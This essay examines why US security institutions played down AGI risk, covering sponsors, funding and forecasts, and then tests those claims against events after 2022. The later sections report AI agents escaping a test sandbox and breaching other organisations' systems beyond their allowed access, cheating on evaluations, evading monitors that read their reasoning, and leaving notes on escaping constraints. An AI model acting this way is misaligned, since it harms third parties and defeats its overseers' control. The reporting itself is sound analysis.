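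This defence works better for an analyst who looked and got the answer wrong than for one who never gave a probability. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38%, which sounds close to dismissal, is 19 times the asteroid risk that Congress had NASA track. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives. JASON called the fear of such an outcome uninformed, but gave the Pentagon no number to weigh against the cost of a research programme.

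The superforecasters thought AI risk deserved attention even though they considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, although superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They probably judged that AI was underfunded compared with other dangers. The question assumed that the money was already set aside for existential risks, so their answers don't show that they would have taken it from the defence budget.

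Security institutions were also well placed to ask for such numbers. Superforecasting grew out of a project that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded from 2011 to improve the community's predictions. In 2016 the White House committee suggested forecasting tournaments as a way to watch for general AI. Steinhardt's contest offered $20,000 in prizes for its four tests, and within a year it showed that people were expecting too little progress.

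## Institutional incentives

Security institutions could have commissioned surveys, forecasting contests and small experiments on AGI fairly cheaply, but they rarely did. Critics often blame incentives, arguing that analysts wrote what their sponsors, employers and colleagues rewarded, and that nobody rewarded writing about AGI. Many contracts, grants and transcripts are public, so readers can easily check who paid and what they wanted, but these records seldom show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

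### Sponsors and their questions

JASON did studies that government agencies commissioned. MITRE, a non-profit research company, managed the panel under a five-year contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but that contract did not itself pay for any studies. An agency that wanted one added a "task order", in effect a small contract of its own, according to an official cited in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). The CIA and the nuclear weapons administration sponsored JASON studies, and the Department of Agriculture sponsored one on evaluating crop production. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored the study of AGI. Aftergood told Motherboard in 2017 that JASON wrote its reports "only because DoD asks for them and is prepared to pay for them".

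This arrangement left JASON's funding vulnerable. In late March 2019, days before the panel's contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for the next one and offered to pay for a single study instead. Within a month, the National Nuclear Security Administration moved to take over the contract. Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep consulting JASON on subjects that included "existential and technologically-amplified threats". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2020), the Pentagon requested no money for this, and the House added $3 million.

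None of this shows that the panel softened its advice. In 2009 JASON had told the Pentagon that its basic research was "broken" and that the government was losing scientific expertise, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON*. The cancellation came two years after the AI report, and Aftergood could not find out why it happened.

The JASON panel's low opinion of AGI came mainly from universities, not from the Pentagon. The panel wrote that its briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, and that nobody briefed it on the department's development programmes. Its low opinion of AGI was also not an obvious way to please a sponsor that hoped for general machine intelligence. The sponsor's influence is clearest in the type of answer the panel gave, which was mostly advice on where to invest.

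RAND's 2019 assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI had an even narrower brief. Tarraf et al. took their three questions from the wording of a statute, and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which existed to speed the department's use of AI, paid for the work. They interviewed experts in the department, other agencies, universities, advisory committees and companies. They could have asked the same people about AGI with little extra work, but neither Congress nor the center had asked them to.

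Sponsors' control over which questions analysts study is the best-documented incentive, and it explains analysts' silence about AGI quite well. It is a poor explanation for JASON's use of the word "uninformed", because JASON's sponsor had asked about AGI directly and had no evident reason to want that answer.

### Deadlines, reputations and academic habits

Short planning horizons are another common explanation. At the March 2018 press briefing launching CNAS's task force on AI, the entrepreneur Amir Husain said that NATO staff had put their buying cycle at five to seven years, while his own industry had "a revolution every 60 days" (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). Officials who would need until 2025 to buy the software of 2018 gave little attention to AGI, which most experts expected around 2060. The speakers also discussed whether the United States was five years ahead of China or only one.

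But armed forces also order ships and aircraft they expect to use for decades, and Horowitz's article looked 20 years ahead. A short planning horizon therefore can't explain why he left out the survey's odds of human-level machines arriving within that time.

Talking about AGI may also have damaged analysts' credibility, since most people knew the idea from films. But it is hard to find first-hand accounts of security analysts losing a job, a grant or an official's attention over AGI. Analysts may have kept such experiences to themselves, or such penalties may have been rarer than critics suppose.

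The 2018 briefing offers a little indirect evidence of stigma. A *Defense News* reporter mentioned a forecast that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had made at the Munich Security Conference. The reporter paraphrased it as saying the world was one to two decades from "an A.I. movie death scenario", and asked how much control people really had over the technology. Scharre replied that current systems could be brittle or biased and that doctored images could fool them, which would matter for screening airport baggage. He did not address Schmidt's forecast. He may have been protecting his reputation, or he may have thought brittleness was the more urgent problem. The reporter's phrase is probably better evidence of stigma than Scharre's reply, since it described an executive's forecast as a movie scenario.

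There is some evidence that concern about AGI did not carry a heavy professional penalty. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith and Cotra worked, gave a large grant to a new institute to be run by Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress had created. Before making the grant, the foundation asked defence, intelligence and policy leaders about him. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* called him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said that people in those fields considered him credible. However, the foundation wanted to justify a grant, and the risks it had in mind went well beyond AGI.

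Horowitz, a leading security scholar, wrote in 2018 that most research on technology and international politics concerned "specific, mature technologies", such as nuclear weapons, or military innovations. Even narrow AI fitted these categories poorly. He thought no armed force had yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation, so he had to adapt his own theory to write about it. Scholars whose method was to study how armies adopted a technology could say almost nothing about AGI, which nobody had built.

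Still, the field did not always wait for a technology to mature before studying it. *The Absolute Weapon*, a book on atomic power and world order that Horowitz cites, appeared in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The journal that had published Horowitz's article later published *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which listed "losing human control" among the risks of military competition in AI. That article was about armies and the pace of war, but editors willing to publish it would probably have considered a careful article on AGI.

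### Companies with something to sell

Husain joined the CNAS task force as the founder of SparkCognition, an AI company in Texas. He told reporters that national security was one of its three main businesses. He also said it was working with the Air Force on using AI to make decisions and on other projects he could not discuss. He called for "some real government funding" for AI and complained that young companies struggled to win Pentagon contracts. His commercial interest in government enthusiasm for AI was therefore public.

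Nothing in the transcript suggests that Husain steered the task force away from loss of control. Scharre set out the agenda before Husain spoke and said that members would not necessarily have to agree on recommendations. Selling to the Pentagon didn't determine a person's view of AGI either. A Boeing employee gave the strongest warning about AGI among the 2016 comments to the White House that MIRI reprinted.

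In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum considered whether companies might deliberately promote doubt about dangerous AI. He judged that most of the scepticism up to then looked like honest intellectual debate, though some of it might be political. He expected that to change if large profits were at stake, citing the tobacco industry, which had paid to keep doubt alive about whether smoking caused cancer. In a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, he argued for preventing false claims from spreading, because they are hard to correct once people believe them.

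In his first paper, Baum warned about what companies might do, but he did not claim to have found anyone doing it. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the defence advisers of 2016 to 2018 were dishonest.

Companies can profit from alarm too. A developer that warns its products may soon threaten humanity is also telling investors that those products will be enormously powerful. It may welcome strict rules that small rivals would find harder to meet. But companies' interests differ, and by 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a lobbying campaign against the people who wanted Congress to act on extreme risks.

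### Funders who feared catastrophe

The security field also received money from people who worried about AGI. Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supported work on catastrophic risks and had a programme on advanced AI. The first grants below paid for outreach by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
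| August 2017 | CNAS | $260,000 | Danzig's report on technological risk, a workshop and speeches |
| September 2018 | CNAS | $400,352 | More outreach by Danzig, including abroad |
| January 2019 | Georgetown University | $55,000,000 over five years | Founding CSET |
| October 2020 | CNAS | $116,744 | Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | General support |

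The grants in the table total about $103 million. Georgetown University announced that CSET, which Matheny was to run, would be the country's largest centre for AI and policy. CNAS later received two more grants for AI policy, of $5.1 million and $8.3 million, according to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife give.

Open Philanthropy made the grant in January 2019 partly because it thought security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. In explaining the grant, it conceded that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were "currently speculative and poorly understood", so it might be too early for the grant to produce useful advice. It also worried that premature, heavy regulation could do harm. The foundation took AGI risk seriously enough to spend $55 million, but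 it was about as uncertain as a fair-minded sceptic would have been. That uncertainty led it to fund more analysis, while many security analysts treated the same uncertainty as a reason to leave the subject alone.

Press coverage of this money peaked in October 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that the network wanted the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, "potentially" crowding out other worries and benefiting leading AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) repeated the findings and called the influence covert.

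The salaries and connections are facts that readers had good reason to want to know. The benefit to AI companies was an inference, hence the word "potentially". "Covert" doesn't fit the think-tank grants well, since Open Philanthropy lists them on its website with the amounts and its reasons. The placement of fellows by 2023 also cannot explain what analysts wrote in 2017.

### Testing the explanation

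Many people without defence money also dismissed AGI risk, which is evidence that the money did not cause the dismissals. The computer scientists and philosophers whom Baum listed as sceptics in 2018 worked at universities or at the Allen Institute for AI, and a quarter of the AAAI Fellows polled in 2016 said superintelligence would never come. Baum disagreed with the sceptics but said they were distinguished scholars, unlike the cranks who attack climate science.

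Some academics dismissed AGI more absolutely than JASON, the Pentagon's advisers, had done. When Motherboard asked Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of a British society for AI research, about JASON's report, he said AGI was "not even possible". He argued that the interesting parts of human experience are too poorly defined for either of the two main methods of AI to describe, and compared hoping for AGI with hoping to dig a tunnel to the moon. Academics have incentives too, and AI researchers may have feared that talk of killer machines would frighten the public or raise hopes they could not meet. But that would be a different explanation from defence sponsorship.

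People with an interest in raising the alarm also shared part of JASON's view. The cosmologist Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He told Motherboard that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, and he was more concerned about autonomous weapons.

Danzig is the best counter-example from within the security establishment. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argued that complex, opaque and novel technologies would produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system rather than any one of its parts. He predicted that the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

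His reasoning runs against the habit in defence planning of relying on military superiority, which deters attacks but not accidents. New technology soon spreads to countries with lower safety standards, so an American lead increases the number of dangerous systems. He thought keeping a person "in the loop" had "little and declining benefit". He wanted the armed forces to plan for failures as well as for enemies, to design systems that recover from them, and to agree on reporting systems and shared controls with America's opponents. He also warned that once a country depends on a technology, regaining control of it would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

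That last warning resembles the argument against waiting for proof that a machine will resist correction. But Danzig did not refer to AGI by name, and his examples included viruses, pathogens and radiation, none of which has goals of its own. He showed that a security insider could write at length about losing control of technology, but not whether one could have done the same about AGI.

The institutions around Danzig did not shun him. Scharre hosted the event when CNAS (2018) launched the report that June, and a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined Danzig there, as did officials from IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But Danzig had already run the Navy and had little to lose, so his reception is a poor guide to what a junior analyst could expect.

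Open Philanthropy paid for his report, so his independence also needs checking. *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security* describes the 2017 grant as money to revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, so he held his views before the money came. When the foundation renewed the grant, it wrote in *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* that the first one had "allowed" him to produce the report. These accounts are compatible because a sponsor can have a large effect without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whose drafts get finished and which officials hear the speeches. The Pentagon has the same power when it chooses which studies to commission.

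Funders who worried about AGI also did not get the institutes they supported to adopt their concerns. In April 2019, 20 months after the first grant, CNAS promoted a commentary in Foreign Affairs (2019) assuring readers that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from people. The best-known early work at CSET, on GPT-3, was about disinformation. The funded institutes wrote about AI safety and misuse, and AGI remained a marginal topic in their work.

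A change in sponsors' interests provides a weaker test of the incentive explanation. In 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and a RAND programme on the geopolitics of AGI commissioned the papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examined how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when it would arrive. Analysts produced work on AGI once institutions asked for it, which fits the incentive explanation. But AI had also improved enormously, which would have drawn attention to the subject regardless of who was paying.

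An analyst in 2018 could have declined to forecast AGI, as CNAS did, and still asked what it would mean for security if it came, so uncertainty about dates was never a complete obstacle. Scepticism has also persisted since AGI became a fashionable subject. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025), reproduced on CNAS's website, maintained that "no one knows whether AGI is possible", and Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, wrote that the excitement about AGI "makes me suspicious".

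### Motive, truth and diligence

A motive for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from warning people about house fires, but house fires do happen. JASON's claim that AGI was not close in 2017 was correct regardless of who paid for it, and the grants to CSET have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

A motive does affect how much to rely on someone's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is more than 30 years away. An independent expert would call it distant 90% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. After hearing the expert call it distant, the reader should raise the estimate to

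0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

An expert whose sponsor prefers that answer might give it 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The same words then raise the estimate only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 54%.

The motive removes most of the value of the expert's word that AGI is not near, but it does not turn that word into evidence that AGI is near. It also doesn't affect the expert's published arguments, because readers can check those directly. This matters a good deal for the security texts, which usually cited other people's forecasts instead of relying on their authors' own.

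Incentives have more bearing on whether analysts were diligent. An analyst working through a client's list of questions has no professional reason to look for evidence outside it, so silence on other topics is only weak evidence of a considered judgment. RAND's silence on AGI therefore reveals almost nothing about what its researchers believed. Congress and the Pentagon wrote the questions, so some of the blame belongs to them rather than to the analysts.

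This excuse does not apply to everyone. JASON heard Russell's briefing on general intelligence, and Horowitz read the survey of machine-learning researchers. Both saw evidence of a small but real risk and gave readers only part of it. No document shows that a sponsor, an employer or a fear of ridicule caused either omission. Haste, limited space or honest disagreement would explain them equally well.

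## What happened after 2022

Events since ChatGPT's release have tested the five claims that recur in the security literature. The outcomes alone don't show whether it was reasonable to make those claims, but they do show which ones an adviser can still rely on.

### General AI is at least decades away

This claim is undecided, and it looks much weaker than it did in 2022. The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon, which METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI model. The model fails more often as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person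 an hour, however long the model itself needs.

When it introduced the measure in March 2025, METR found that models almost always completed tasks that take people a few minutes, but could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled office work, such as a remote assistant's. METR wrote that capabilities were rising fast "in some sense", but it could not tell how much this mattered outside the tests.

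Ajeya Cotra, whose computing model had put transformative AI around 2050, now works at METR. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. By early March a newer Claude model had scored about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

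METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is the top of the range Cotra thought likely, and the year was not yet over. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, which would have taken more than 18 months at the pace of 2019 to 2025. Models did it in about ten months, but the comparison is rough because METR's set of tasks changed in between.

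In the same update, METR reported that it had asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

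Data from inside the companies are less flattering than the chart. OpenAI reported in November that its agents, models that carry out a series of actions on a computer, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Russian technology site iXBT gives these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. Yet staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models.

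In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to dispute METR's chart. He applies a higher standard, an 80% chance of success. Extrapolations from test scores imply that the best models should meet it on tasks of six to nine hours, but he estimates that they meet it on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected.

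Differences in measurement explain some of this gap. METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times faster, so a week on METR's scale could take that specialist half a day. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they ask of the agents as the agents improved. If researchers now hand over harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress. Neither point accounts for a gap of 33 to 41 times, and Naam is probably right that the chart overstates how much work a company can hand over today. He has shown less about the trend, since OpenAI's figures for the longer tasks more than doubled in about half a year.

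The most disputed evidence concerns whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case extrapolating from the past would underestimate the pace of progress. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It gave little weight to polls in which staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

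Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, saying it would help competitors, and was preparing to go public at the time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. OpenAI published more data and found much less acceleration. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI measured a gain of 14 points a year across the industry from late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is 17% faster, compared with METR's central estimate of 100% for Anthropic. Naam suggests that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites two economists who find that higher spending explains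 much of the rest.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will become extremely dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now expects runaway progress in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months AI will have caused a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. Mother Jones, which quotes both, describes Christiano's view as an outlier even among people who work on AI risk, most of whom think the extreme dangers are a few years away. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares their worry, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the odds of machines fully automating AI research in 2027 are somewhat less than even, and warns that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

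The political scientist Jon Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in all areas. He argues that computers have no stake in anything and cannot make the moral and institutional commitments that human judgment depends on. His estimate depends heavily on his definition, because a system could do most jobs without ever meeting it.

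How well the old forecasts hold up also depends on their definitions of AGI. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service described human-level intelligence across "a broad range of tasks". The systems of late 2026 arguably come close to this, since they can do a week's programming and outperform people in much of mathematics. They are still far from JASON's "any task", because they can't design a useful test or run a household. The White House committee forecast that human-level machines were very unlikely before 2036. With ten years left, that may still prove right, but "very unlikely" is hard to defend now.

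### Current methods are no step towards it

JASON's version of this claim, that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", has turned out to be wrong. The systems that forecasters now argue about are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, as GPT-3 was, though developers have added several further stages of training.

One method is learning from human judgments. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the first model to give answers that the second model rates higher. This turned a program that continues any text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT was the first famous product to use the method.

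A second addition lets the model write out its working. GPT-3, which had to give its answer at once, usually got two-digit multiplication wrong. A model that can show its working might solve 47 × 36 by writing that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that these add up to 1,692. The model uses each line it has written to predict the next, so several easy predictions replace one hard one. Longer working takes more computation each time someone uses the model, which gave developers another way to improve results by using more computation once larger training runs began to bring smaller gains.

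Developers then combined written reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts are correct, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but poorly for choosing a research topic, which nobody can score quickly. One would therefore expect the weakness in judgment that METR found. Finally, engineers connected models to other software so that a model's output can run a command. The result returns to the model as new text, and an agent repeats this cycle for hours.

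The GPT-3 paper had named human judgments and reinforcement learning as likely additions to scaling. So the critics who said in 2020 that scale alone would not be enough made a reasonable argument, and developers acted on it while continuing to use the networks.

Many researchers still think current approaches will fall short of AGI. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites an AAAI survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and dealing with the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a return to systems that manipulate explicit symbols. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and a co-author argued that a system trained on language alone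 would never approximate human intelligence.

The survey question was whether scaling up current methods would be enough. A method can fall short on its own and still supply most of the eventual design, so the 76% result doesn't show that current methods are no step toward AGI. Language models could also contribute without being part of the design. If they make AI researchers even 20% faster, they bring forward whatever comes next, including the symbolic or embodied systems that their critics prefer. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects, also in the Brookings commentary, that general intelligence requires feeling, which language models have no mechanism to support. That may be true of minds, but it isn't relevant to AGI as the security analysts defined it, by the tasks a machine can do.

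### Fear of an existential threat is uninformed

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, which Brookings reprints, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not LeCun, who had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning.

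A few hundred signatures can't show what "most computer scientists" believed, and the company heads had a commercial interest in the subject. But Hinton had just left Google, and he and Bengio clearly understood neural networks, so JASON's word "uninformed" doesn't fit the people who hold the fear. Mark Beall applied the point to the Pentagon in a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, saying that when the people building these systems are worried, "only a fool would dismiss that warning" with certainty.

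The incidents of 2026 are only partial evidence on whether the fear is correct. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public use. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), call it the first publicly known case of its kind. OpenAI had given the models a cybersecurity test, and they tried to get the answers without any person directing them to. METR later examined the records. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was out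 of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Other cases followed, most of them on a smaller scale.

- In September came news that an OpenAI agent had got past the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that investigators found no patient records among them.
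- In October Anthropic stopped giving its models live internet access in internal tests, after Claude had submitted a form without authorisation, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026).
- On 15 October India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, disclosed that agents under test by AI developers had entered the systems of Indian organisations and read business records, some of them personal or confidential. It named neither the developers nor the victims and gave no total.

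Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, adds a case in which an agent altered another organisation's database, part of a list of stories that he says "once sounded like science fiction".

These incidents are poor evidence about extinction. In the best-documented one, the agents were trying to score well on a test, and nothing published suggests an aim that lasted beyond it. The damage was limited to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, repaired the faults and reported the intrusion to the police, so the usual remedies worked once people knew what had happened. On Carlsmith's list of premises, the step after power-seeking systems come into use is a trillion dollars of damage, and these incidents caused far less. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* makes a similar point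 about India, where the advisory gives no grounds for attributing malice to the software. The article distinguishes such cases from a September campaign of misuse, in which criminals compromised at least 395 organisations in 48 countries with AI agents that did what their operators wanted.

These incidents are much better evidence about mechanism. Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other computers to win more games, was a thought experiment. In July 2026, AI systems broke into another company's computers because doing so would help them score. Carlsmith had also listed escape from a contained environment among the warnings he expected from weaker systems. Analysts in 2018 could truthfully say that no AI system outside a toy setting had acquired access against its operators' wishes to serve its own objective, but that is no longer true.

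OpenAI apparently did not learn what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the break-in publicly. None of the Indian organisations noticed anything until the developers told them, and Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that some suffered repeated intrusions within days because they had not fully closed the gaps. The public record is probably incomplete. Scanlon and Egan quote an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. They also cite a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's systems, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape internal constraints. If the report is accurate, this is closer than the break-in to the behaviour that loss-of-control theory predicts, but it is one press report, and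 nobody has said whether the notes had any effect.

According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some trials it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. A clean test result from such a model is less reassuring. The claim that fear of AGI is uninformed has therefore failed, but whether the fear is justified remains open and may become harder to settle by testing.

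### Narrow applications will matter most to militaries for two decades

Horowitz's two decades run to 2038, so it is too early to refute this claim outright. For the first half of the period it has held fairly well on the battlefield. In March 2025, CNAS launched a project on AI in future warfare and cited AI-enabled targeting tools and autonomous drones already affecting conflicts "from Ukraine to the Red Sea" (CNAS 2025). These are the kind of systems analysts described in 2018, which do particular jobs such as finding a target in a video feed or keeping a drone on course.

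Much military AI is more routine than this. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, told the Senate in a statement that the US Air Force had begun using AI to show how a budget decision would affect the rest of its programme. Adding a squadron of fighters, for example, changes the need for staff, bases and spare aircraft. Other software reads the sensors on ships and jets and predicts when each will need maintenance. These uses fit Horowitz's theory well, because their value depends on how far an organisation will change its habits to use them.

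General-purpose models have complicated the claim. By early 2026 the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over its use of Claude, a family of models that office workers and programmers also use. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) explains that the department wanted the most capable models without the company's restrictions, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned against domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. Since the department was willing to fight over access to a general-purpose model, it evidently expects such models to matter.

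The change is clearest in computer security. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety rules. The model's cyber skill came with its general programming skill, and OpenAI had not built it as a cyber weapon. The models that entered Hugging Face were also general-purpose. An analyst who advised a cyber command in 2018 to expect specialised tools until 2038 would have been wrong within eight years. The forecast still looks sound for drones, targeting and logistics.

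### The pressing dangers are brittle, unpredictable or hacked systems

This claim has held up best, and the failures it describes have continued in far more capable systems. Brookings reported in July 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time. A smaller model did so nearly 60% of the time, but 37% is still far too often for a staff officer to rely on. Brookings also cited a study by Apple researchers in which models that write out their reasoning failed on complicated versions of simple puzzles. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newest OpenAI model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he had seen was negative.

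AI systems also remain easy to turn against their owners. In an April commentary, CNAS (2026) described large language models as vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from alarming findings, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems. It found that 76% had not run for 60 days and that 22.9% had at least one trigger that accepts requests without proper checks, according to Help Net Security. Most companies had nobody responsible for removing old agents.

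The CNAS primer of 2018 was mostly about systems that stop working properly, but many of the failures since 2023 involve systems that work very well towards the wrong goal. METR found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had cheated or tried to. Scanlon and Egan, who cite both findings, also describe a model that was asked to prevent sorting errors in a list and deleted the list. The primer had listed similar cases in games but treated them as another kind of unreliability.

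The analysts identified the right class of danger, but the safeguard they relied on works poorly against the worst part of it. CNAS had advised human supervisors to step in when a system began to fail. A supervisor can see that a drone is flying in circles, but a model that reaches the right answer by a forbidden method appears to be succeeding, and in July about a week passed before anyone at OpenAI intervened.

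### What RAND and CNAS now write

The institutions that once left AGI out of their work now publish on it regularly. RAND's 2019 study of the Pentagon assessed machines that learn from labelled examples. By September 2025 RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House were publishing five papers on the race for AGI, with Horowitz among the editors. Most of the papers treat AGI as a problem between states. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing at the other's progress. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, in her view. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. James Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, and worries more that it will help small groups build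 weapons of mass destruction.

Supporters of the incentive explanation can point to RAND's funding. RAND lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the donors or advisers behind the gifts to its AGI programme, and says that donors have no influence over findings. Money from people who fear AGI therefore helped put the subject on RAND's agenda, as Pentagon money had helped keep it off.

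RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* also makes an argument about priority that would have applied equally in 2018. It observes that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind recent shocks, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly did not plan for the hardest forms these might take. It treats AGI as a possibility and calls on governments to prepare for it on that basis, which an adviser can accept without any view on when AGI might arrive.

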